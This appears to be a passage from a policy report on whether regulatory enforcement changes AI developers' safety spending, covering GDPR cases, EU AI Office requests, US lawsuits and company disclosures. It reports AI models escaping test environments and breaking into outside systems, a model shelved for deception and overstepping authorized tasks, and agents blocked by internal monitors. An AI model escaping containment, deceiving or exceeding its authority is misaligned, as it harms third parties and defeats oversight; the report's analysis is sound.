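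According to a draft paper, Johnson (2017), OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices in May 2009 to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. The offices sent these releases to local newspapers and trade publications. Before that, the regions had differed widely. The Midwestern office used a cutoff of $100,000, and some offices issued almost no press releases.

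OSHA did not make the cutoff public, so employers could not aim to stay just below it. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty was probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first was likely to appear in the newspaper. Johnson compared what inspectors later found at other workplaces near each one.

After a press release about one workplace's punishment, inspectors found 1.7 fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, a fall of 73%. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28 to 48%. Publicity about a neighbour's punishment thus seems to have had more effect on employers than being inspected themselves. Serious accidents also became less common at the neighbouring workplaces, so employers were improving safety as well as their paperwork.

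Johnson estimates in the published version that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The estimate in the draft was 40 or more, so the figure depends heavily on how it is calculated. Even 40 inspections would cost far more than a press release.

Compliance improved only in areas with strong unions, where workers could use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. If employers had mainly learned that OSHA was stricter than they thought, compliance should have improved in other areas too, so these employers may not have been afraid of OSHA. The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers might reduce the effect in future.

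Other research gives regulators' reputation a larger role. Johnson cites a 2005 study by Shimshack and Ward, which found that environmental inspections ending in a fine substantially reduced violations across the state, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect. In another 2005 study, Thornton and colleagues surveyed 233 manufacturers. Those that recalled more enforcement actions against other firms were more likely to say they had improved their environmental performance, although firms that care about the environment may also pay more attention to such news.

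Nobody has measured general deterrence among AI developers, and the workplace results carry over only partly. The few companies that build frontier models hear about every case against a rival even without a press release, so publicity adds less information. But skilled AI researchers can easily change employers, which may give them some of the influence that unions gave the workers in Johnson's study. A developer publicly found to be careless might lose staff as well as money.

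### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, brought the first major enforcement case against a generative AI product. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy.

OpenAI had no main establishment in the EU at the time, so every national authority could act against it. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, lifted its ban on ChatGPT after about four weeks, once OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, and asked users to confirm that they were old enough. The age check was the closest to a safeguard, but a child could pass it by giving a false answer.

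Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban and later investigations in other countries with pushing OpenAI and its competitors to set up European offices and appoint data protection officers. Its conclusion that none of this would have happened voluntarily goes too far, because a company with millions of European customers has other reasons to open an office there.

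The Garante kept investigating, and in December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine, the first under the GDPR for generative AI, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reported. The regulator found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, told users too little, failed to report the March breach properly, and had no age verification. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period.

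By then OpenAI had a lead authority in another country. It had incorporated an Irish company on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban. On 15 February 2024 the Irish DPC recognized that company as OpenAI's main establishment, less than three weeks after the Garante formally charged OpenAI. The other national authorities investigating ChatGPT passed their files to the DPC, but the Garante issued its own decision.

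In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled both the fine and the campaign. It published its reasoning in May (PPC Land, 2026). The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority if a company acquires a main establishment before the final decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before the change. The court replied that it would then have to examine OpenAI's conduct just to determine which authority had jurisdiction.

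The court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. Under the court's reasoning, when TikTok moved responsibility to Ireland, the Dutch authority might have had to give up its whole case against the company, including the part about a violation that had already ended.

OpenAI's choice of Ireland isn't clear evidence of forum shopping. A company may open an office in Dublin to deal with one regulator instead of thirty, without expecting leniency, and the Rome court made no finding about OpenAI's motives. Still, other developers can learn from the judgment that a national authority's case may end if the company sets up elsewhere in time. The new lead authority can then pursue the violation, but by March 2026 no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

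### Pauses and bans without a fine

The DPC got two AI projects changed in less time than the Garante spent defending its fine. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train AI on what European adults had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. The DPC then asked the EDPB how the GDPR applies to AI training, and the Board adopted an opinion that December. When Meta resumed the plan in May 2025, it gave users clearer notices and an easier way to object, removed some identifying details from the data, and filtered the model's output.

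X had already begun using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the High Court to stop this, the first time any lead authority had used such powers against an AI product. X agreed to permanently stop the disputed processing, and the case ended in September, but the DPC later opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training.

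Italy blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, after its developer replied that European law did not apply to it. The ban was still in force in March 2026.

| Case | What the company did | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Blocked Italian users for about four weeks, then added a privacy notice, a training opt-out and an age check | Delay, notice and a weak safeguard |
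| Meta's AI training | Waited almost a year, then improved notices and objections, reduced identifying data and filtered output | Delay, notice and privacy safeguards |
| X's Grok | Stopped using the disputed European posts for training | Privacy safeguard |
| DeepSeek in Italy | Did not meet the Garante's demands | No known safeguard; loss of market access |

The DPC took weeks to stop X and more than four and a half years to reach its decision on Facebook's advertising. A developer that cannot train on the data it wants immediately starts losing time to its competitors, while a fine may be years away. In all four cases the regulator threatened the company's access to data or to a market, and in the three cases where the company changed something, it did so before any fine.

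Other companies learned more about the law from Meta's case than from X's. X settled, so the High Court never ruled on whether the training was legal. Meta's pause led to the EDPB opinion, an example of how regulators can clarify the law for a whole industry without fining anyone. Under the opinion, developers may be able to rely on a "legitimate interest" instead of consent, but illegal training could also make later use of the model illegal.

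Italy's ban on ChatGPT may have made Google more willing to delay the European launch of its own chatbot, Bard. Google postponed the launch in June 2023, two months after the ban, when Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) said it had not received enough information. Google launched Bard a month later with more privacy controls. But the DPC had also contacted Google directly, so the delay is weak evidence that enforcement against one firm deters others.

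All of these changes concern personal data, and developers can make most of them in one jurisdiction without making them elsewhere. For example, Meta can give Europeans a way to object to training on their data without offering it to Americans. None of the cases tested whether a regulator could make a developer spend more on preventing dangerous capabilities or on securing its models.

### The AI Office's first requests

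The AI Office first formally used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it requested information from AI companies. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Office asked the 30 or so companies about copyright, but asked only some developers of the most advanced models about safety.

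The safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. An inspector with access could check most of these.

The Office, which has said it prefers to start with informal dialogue, wrote mainly to companies that had not cooperated informally. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, told Euractiv that the Office had skipped some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. It sent the copyright questions to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal requests.

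Other companies could learn that staying silent brings scrutiny. A false or incomplete answer can also lead to a fine (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) calls the requests a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. If Shimshack and Ward's result holds for AI, inquiries that never end in a penalty will have little effect on other developers.

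The start of enforcement seems to have changed at least one kind of behaviour. Bertuzzi's *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (2026) reported that in March 2026 larger providers were still reluctant to share information, including the mandatory summary of training data. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Dublin research group AIAL, counted 39 summaries by 7 August and estimated that 20 more were missing. Many of the 39 had appeared as the enforcement date arrived.

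Websites reacted in much the same way when the GDPR became enforceable. A training summary also takes little work to produce and is easy to check, so developers would probably meet this duty first. If no fines follow, developers could let their documents go out of date, as tracking returned on the websites.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had reached the internet during tests and broken into other organizations' computer systems. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported on 31 July that both companies had told the European Commission before they told the public. In September, a Commission spokesman said that providers should get their house in order and reminded them that the Commission could restrict or recall a model.

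Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. The AI Office had sent the companies formal requests after finding the documents they volunteered insufficient. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the Office's questions to advanced developers included whether their models run in environments they cannot escape.

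The case depends on whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the exemption very clearly applies here. He thought it a stretch to treat a model as in service because it had escaped from a test.

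An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not police testing itself, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's model broke into, has European customers. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. That comparison supports holding someone responsible for the damage, but it doesn't establish that the Act does so.

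The text of the Act gives some support to each side. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and a model loose on the internet is in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an accident hardly fits that definition. However, some duties begin before release. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows that it is building one of the most advanced models, which suggests that development is at least partly the Commission's concern.

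The Commission could also argue that the incidents show poor risk assessment. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter expect this argument. It would be strongest if the model was already on sale, or if the weak security also affected models on sale, because the Commission would then be enforcing a duty that applies to a released model and using the test only as evidence.

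Whether the Act applies before a model's release matters for safety investment because a secure testing environment is an indivisible measure. If the Act applies only from release, the developer faces no European penalty for its riskiest experiments and has a reason to keep a dangerous model in internal use for longer.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission might open formal proceedings in December or January, but none had begun by 6 December. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing both companies' replies. If proceedings begin, the Commission must follow a regulation that took effect in August, which lets a company see the file and respond to preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A fine would therefore take time, and a court challenge would prolong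 the process.

The inquiry could also discourage disclosure. Both companies reported their incidents and now face a possible fine, while a developer that never searched its records has nothing to report. The AI Act's scientific panel told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported. If the Commission punishes the original security failure but reduces the fine for early reporting, other developers will have less reason to stay quiet.

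### Cases in the United States

American authorities have mostly used older consumer protection powers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported. The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, among other harms. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states.

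Most attorneys general have not sued, although they could bring similar cases. Enforcement is therefore uneven, but so far this is weak evidence about OpenAI's incentives. The company offers much the same chatbot in every state, so it would probably change the product nationwide if a few states won large penalties or a court order. If those states lost, the others would probably be less inclined to sue.

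The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Bot Mutiny reports that on 14 October the agency demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. It has not accused either company of breaking the law. If the agency obtains an order over a misleading safety claim, other developers will learn that such claims can have legal consequences. They might respond by improving their safeguards or by claiming less about safety.

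A private lawsuit could settle who pays when a model escapes. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in, which it argues violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI says the case has no merit. The suit does not depend on whether testing falls under the AI Act, so an American court might rule on responsibility before a European one does.

None of these actions tests California's SB 53, and there appears to have been no public case under the law in its first eleven months. Until there is one, developers can't tell from experience whether a court would treat a vague promise in a safety framework as binding.

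### The Digital Services Act

According to Euronews, the EU's first AI cases will set important precedents. The closest comparison for judging that claim is enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission enforces that law directly against the largest platforms, just as its AI Office enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, soon after the law's duties first applied to the largest platforms in late August.

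The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after the case began. It found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users, that its advertising archive was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers who were entitled to public data. X has challenged the decision in court.

Another early case moved much faster. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users in France and Spain for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. In August, 105 days after the case began, it made a binding promise to withdraw them permanently from the EU. The rewards were new and easy to remove from one market, so TikTok lost little by giving them up.

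Neither case clearly led other platforms to comply. In July 2024, the Commission publicly warned X that it appeared to be breaking the rule on researchers' access to data. Fifteen months later, in October 2025, the Commission reached the same preliminary view about Meta and TikTok. They may have interpreted the rule differently from the Commission, or they may have been waiting to see whether X would be punished.

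This record gives little support to the idea that one early case can discipline an industry for years. Opening a case shows that the regulator is willing to investigate, but companies that disagree with its reading of the law can still wait for a final decision, and then for a court ruling. A lasting effect can't be ruled out, because nobody knows how the platforms would have behaved if the Commission had done nothing, and some of their compliance never becomes public.

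### When a regulator loses

A regulator's defeat in court can undo part of what other firms learned from a first case. The Rome court annulled OpenAI's fine within days of Luxembourg's Administrative Court cancelling the €746 million fine that the country's privacy regulator had imposed on Amazon in 2021. Cross-Border Data Forum called the combined message to companies hard to miss.

The two judgments should affect expectations differently. The Luxembourg court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but held that the regulator had not properly assessed Amazon's degree of fault or whether the fine was proportionate. The regulator can reconsider and impose a new penalty. A company with similar advertising has learned that a fine may come later or be smaller, but it has little reason to think its conduct is legal.

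The Rome judgment lowers the expected GDPR penalty from Italian, French or German regulators acting alone for a developer with its main establishment in Ireland. The expected penalty from the Irish regulator is unchanged. The judgment changes little for a developer with no European establishment until the developer opens one.

A defeat over the testing exemption would do more damage. If the EU's courts ruled that the AI Act does not apply when a model escapes from a test, every developer would learn that one of the most dangerous stages of its work lies outside the Act. The AI Office could not fix that with better evidence or more staff, so legislators would have to amend the law. The Commission would have a better chance of winning a case about a model already on sale, such as one whose developer failed to report a serious incident. But developers would learn little from that win about what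 they must do before release.

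## What AI developers have spent on, and why

So far, AI developers have had almost no fines or court rulings about safety to guide their spending. If enforcement has affected that spending, it has mostly done so through what developers expect regulators to do. The effect is hard to detect because developers rarely publish safety budgets and have many other reasons to spend on safety.

### Published figures

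Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic added that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model. The share therefore doesn't measure the company's whole safety effort, which also includes, for example, salaries and the sales Anthropic gives up when it delays a model. That week ended 13 days before the AI Office could enforce anything, so a later estimate made the same way would be a useful comparison.

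Anthropic also described how it monitors the AI agents that work inside the company. One system checks actions before an agent takes them. In August 2026 it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 records a week for a closer look, and people review only the 50 or so most urgent. These numbers are a better guide than the 6% to where extra money could go, since a regulator could ask for more human reviewers.

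In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years, to a new team that would work out how to control superhuman AI. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. *Fortune* reported that the team never got the promised share. California can now enforce the promises large developers make in their safety frameworks, which gives those developers a reason to leave budgets out.

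Outsiders mostly see what safety spending produces, such as safety frameworks, model reports, outside tests and delayed releases. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on this kind of evidence. It does not grade spending on protecting models from theft, because companies rarely disclose it.

### Anthropic's prospectus

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus for its share offering. American accounting rules require a company to report its research and development costs, but not how much it spent on safety. Prospectuses do describe risks at length. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of them in the roughly 300-page filing. Anthropic warned that its models increasingly carry out its safety research and could undermine that research if they are misaligned. It also warned that its ability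 to measure alignment may decline as models get better at hiding their objectives.

It also warned that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is a company's own description of Shavell's judgment-proof problem. Anthropic could afford ordinary fines, however. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its cash at $131 billion. If it earned that much every quarter, the AI Act's maximum fine would be about $2 billion, or 1.5% of its cash. The maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 equals about eight minutes of revenue at that rate.

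Anthropic told investors that its views on safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The simplest model of deterrence predicts the opposite, that a company has less to fear from the government if it spends more on safety. In a recent example, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated illegally, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

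Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expects such treatment often. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing, because it wants to sound like a normal business. Either way, the filing is weak evidence of what the company spends on safety.

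### Developers under the same law

All developers that sell general-purpose models in the EU answer to the AI Office, but they have responded differently to its voluntary Code of Practice. Signing gives a provider an agreed way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines. Companies that don't sign must prove compliance another way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

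The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It said that it "supports AI safety", in a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, but objected to other parts of the Code, especially the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that go far beyond the AI Act, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. No large Chinese developer is on the list.

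The table compares these choices with the grades a panel of seven experts gave the companies in July 2026. The scores run from 0 to 4.3.

| Developer | Code of Practice | Grade (score) | Grade in winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed in full | C+ (2.66) | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed in full | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Signed in full, as Google | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | Refused | D+ (1.32) | D |
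| Z.ai | Not on the list | D- (0.88) | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not on the list | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | Not on the list | F (0.47) | D |
| Mistral | Signed in full | F (0.33) | Not graded |

The highest-scoring company and the lowest, Mistral, both signed the whole Code. Meta signed none of it but scored twice as high as xAI, which had signed the safety chapter. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Full signatories averaged 1.82, against 0.84 for the other five companies, but signing is itself one of the index's 37 indicators, and a company that already had a large safety team gave up little by signing. Mistral's last place also shows that a European headquarters did not guarantee careful practice, at least before enforcement began.

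The grades measure openness as well as safety. The panel worked mainly from public documents and a survey, and the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Mistral may do more safety work than it publishes. The nine companies' legal duties also differ, because the strictest apply only to the largest companies or the riskiest models. Even so, a gap this wide among companies selling in the same markets suggests that much of it comes from something other than the law.

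### Before and after the laws took effect

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, between the two sets of grades. Of the eight companies graded both times, only Meta improved, and four got worse. The second assessment had one more panel member and two new indicators, so small changes in grade mean little, but there is no sign of a general improvement.

Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 in December 2025, days before the law took effect. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. These frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

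Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if a model approached certain limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement. Fear of lawsuits over these promises may have contributed, but competition is the more likely reason, since some of the companies made their pledges conditional on what competitors do.

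Legal duties seem to have achieved little when nobody could enforce them. The AI Act's transparency rules began to apply in August 2025, a year before the AI Office could punish violations. That year the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 out of 100, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The index had added new questions and less open companies, so the fall overstates the change in disclosure.

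The effect of the August 2026 date is harder to assess. Many of the training-data summaries that AIAL counted were published around then, but the evidence behind the July grades ends on 3 June. No independent study has yet compared safety practices before and after enforcement began.

### Versions for one market

Developers have often treated one region differently, much as websites vary their trackers by country. Few of these cases involve dangerous capabilities.

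The closest example to a safety measure involved Grok. In January 2026, after users had made the chatbot produce sexualized images of real people, regulators in several countries opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it. X, the social network that offers Grok, then stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. That restriction applied to users everywhere, but X blocked the generation of such images only in places where they are illegal. Journalists soon found that Grok's separate app would still make them.

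Meta's 2024 decision about its Llama models is a rare chance to compare two regulators with nearly the same rules. Meta said it would not release a new image-interpreting model in the EU because it found European regulation unpredictable. Axios reported that Meta would still release the model in the United Kingdom, whose data protection law is almost identical to the GDPR, because it saw less uncertainty there. That September, the Llama 3.2 licence barred European companies from using the models that handle images, although Europeans could use other companies' products built on them. Meta responded to how it expected regulators to apply the law, as the premise about uneven enforcement predicts. But Meta was also campaigning against European rules, and withholding a model was a way to pressure regulators.

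In a similar case, Texas sued Meta in February 2022. It was the first time the state had sued a company under its facial data law, which was more than a decade old. That May, Meta switched off some face filters and avatars in Texas and in Illinois, where private citizens can sue over facial data. Meta denied that the filters used face recognition and said it wanted to avoid meritless lawsuits. The text of the Texas law had not changed, so the lawsuit is the obvious explanation for the timing.

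Other delays have weaker links to safety regulators. Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones until spring 2025 and blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but kept it out of the EU, Switzerland and the United Kingdom until the end of February. The AI Act doesn't apply in Switzerland or the United Kingdom, so it can't fully explain the delay. No developer appears to have withheld a frontier model from California because of SB 53.

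### Changes that reach every customer

China's government has clearly changed how developers train models that people use worldwide, but for censorship rather than safety. It reviews public chatbots before launch, and developers must show that the model refuses politically sensitive questions. They build some of these refusals into the model itself, so a Chinese model may avoid the subject of the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings even when it runs on a computer in Europe. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to remove this behaviour. The rule may work so well because a regulator can test for such refusals just by asking the model questions.

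The Future of Life Institute reports that, within days of the public release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension under an export-control directive that cited national security. Fable 5 was a safeguarded successor to Mythos, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to offer without tight restrictions, mainly because of its ability to find flaws in software. Anthropic imposed those restrictions before the department acted and before the AI Office had any powers.

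Two decisions from the autumn of 2026 look like the safety investment a strict regulator would want, but regulation may not have caused either.

Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited two to seven weeks longer for a new flagship.

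Regulators may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to delay the model. By then the AI Office had sent its first requests, and OpenAI had told the Commission about the break-ins by its models. SB 53 also requires the company to follow its own framework. But OpenAI had a commercial reason to delay too, since few businesses would trust their files to a model that oversteps its instructions. The company cited its own standards, and no regulator is known to have asked for the delay. OpenAI held the model back everywhere, as it would have for any of these reasons, so the delay's geographic scope doesn't show which ones mattered.

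Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so removing the material gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. In November, Moonshot published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anyone can now run the model on their own computers, where Moonshot can't monitor its use or block European users. A company that plans to publish a model's weights has to build its main safeguards into the model itself.

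Moonshot said it wanted to limit misuse. It has not signed the Code of Practice, and no regulator is known to have demanded the change. Chinese authorities might have privately encouraged the change, or Moonshot might have feared being blamed, and perhaps banned abroad, if criminals used its model in a major attack.

### Other reasons to spend on safety

A serious failure would hurt a developer in several ways at once. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower launches and lost trust among business customers. A safeguard that prevents the failure avoids all of these harms, so even the managers who approve it might not be able to say how much of the spending is due to regulators.

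The order of events sometimes helps explain why a developer adopted a safety measure. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI. About a week later the company announced parental controls for ChatGPT, which it introduced in September. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children only after the announcement. The lawsuit and its publicity therefore explain the controls better than the inquiry does, although OpenAI may have expected the inquiry.

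Insurers could in principle require safeguards as a condition of cover. They have less influence over the worst risks, because a developer that can't buy enough cover for those risks has no premium to reduce by being careful.

Reputation matters most to companies that market themselves as safe. The Future of Life Institute publishes its grades partly to create reputational pressure, but xAI's grade fell from D to F, which suggests that some developers can tolerate a bad grade. Staff pressure also has limits. When the leaders of OpenAI's team on superhuman AI left, one publicly accused the company of neglecting safety, but OpenAI still closed the team.

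Anthropic provides the best evidence that conviction is a motive, since it gave up government business rather than drop its two restrictions. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people it affects and a stated public purpose. A company controlled by its founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust without a financial stake can elect most of the board. This structure lets managers spend more on safety than shareholders would like, but it sets no minimum. However, the refusal may also have pleased employees and some customers, and Anthropic still weakened its promise to pause.

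Competition mostly discourages safety spending. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus shows that the company won't slow frontier development unilaterally. Enforcement could help by assuring each developer that its rivals must bear the same cost, which is how rules for both companies raised safety in the model by Laufer and colleagues. Anthropic has supported state laws that make developers publish their safety practices, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency is no longer enough. This support doesn't prove concern for safety, because a company that already meets a standard has a commercial reason to want it imposed on others, but it suggests that Anthropic expects the laws to affect its competitors.

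### Why nobody has measured the effect of enforcement

A good study would follow developers, or their products, before and after some of them changed regulator while others did not. Charoenwong and colleagues could do this with investment advisers because Congress moved a whole class of them to a different regulator at once. There are too few frontier developers for a similar study. If a stricter regulator took over one of the nine graded companies and that company then improved the most, chance alone would produce this result one time in nine. If two companies moved and both improved more than the other seven, the probability of this happening by chance would fall to one in 36, but legislation rarely creates such comparisons. New York's law won't help much, because it covers the same companies as California's.

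Companies also knew two years ahead when the AI Office's powers would begin, so their spending may have risen long before August 2026. The break-ins became public that summer too, and in September Anthropic's chief executive called for a coordinated slowdown of AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* warns that its figures would probably shift if developers agreed to a slowdown.

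The data are improving. Anthropic called computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The company plans to let outside evaluators work inside it and check such figures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that every developer log all its computing power by purpose and publish the totals. The proposal is meant to verify a slowdown, but the same logs would show whether safety work grew after a regulator acted.

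Measurements of safety spending would need to be very accurate. Dean and Larsen think that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, the error would be larger than the total Anthropic devoted to safety in its July estimate, which was 6% of only the computing power used for research. Developers would also have a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety research once regulators monitored safety spending.

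Comparing products may work better than comparing companies, because there are more products. Since July 2026 the AI Office has supervised most developers' own chatbots, while national authorities have continued to supervise start-ups' products built on licensed models. Researchers could test both groups every month, for instance by sending them the same dangerous requests. But most national authorities had barely started work by July, so there is no real record of their supervision of the developers' chatbots to compare with the AI Office's.

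Researchers could also compare a single developer's newer models with its older ones, which generally have until August 2027 to comply with the AI Act. This holds the company's reputation, staff and convictions constant. Newer models are more capable and would get more safety work anyway, but that can't explain a sudden burst of testing and documentation on old models just before their deadline. Researchers would have to start measuring now to detect such a burst, and developers might retire the old models first.

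## Ways to organize the oversight of frontier models

Legislators are designing regulators for frontier models before anyone has measured how enforcement affects developers' safety spending. They could borrow from four arrangements used in other industries.

| Arrangement | Who opens a case | Who pays | If the regulator does nothing | Closest AI scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central regulator | The regulator | Taxpayers | Nobody else can enforce the same rule | The EU's AI Office |
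| A lead regulator that others can overrule | Usually the lead | Taxpayers in the lead's country | Others can rarely start a case themselves | GDPR cases about AI training |
| Several regulators with full parallel powers | Any of them | Taxpayers in each territory | Another regulator can bring the case | U.S. state attorneys general |
| Private inspectors under public supervision | The inspector reports; a public authority punishes | The developer | The inspector's reports have little effect | Licensed verifiers in a House bill |

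### What makes frontier models different

Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a regulator could keep staff at each of them all year, which workplace inspectors can't do at the workplaces they cover. But with so few developers, an inspector who falls out with one has offended a large share of the companies that might later offer them a job.

Developers must do much of the most expensive safety work either for all markets or for none. One strict regulator can therefore protect customers everywhere, but a costly safeguard can become unprofitable in every market if the regulator of a large one is lenient.

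Developers also replace models faster than regulators finish investigations. OpenAI shelved one flagship model and released its successor within two months, while the GDPR's new rules allow 15 months for an ordinary investigation. A regulator that examines one model at a time will usually be judging a product that customers have stopped using. It would do better to examine how the developer tests and secures all its models.

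Finally, fines can't repair the worst harms. Bank supervisors learned a great deal from the failures of small banks, whose depositors were insured. Nobody can insure against a model that helps cause a pandemic, so a system of oversight that improves only after its first disaster is poorly suited to frontier models.

### One central regulator

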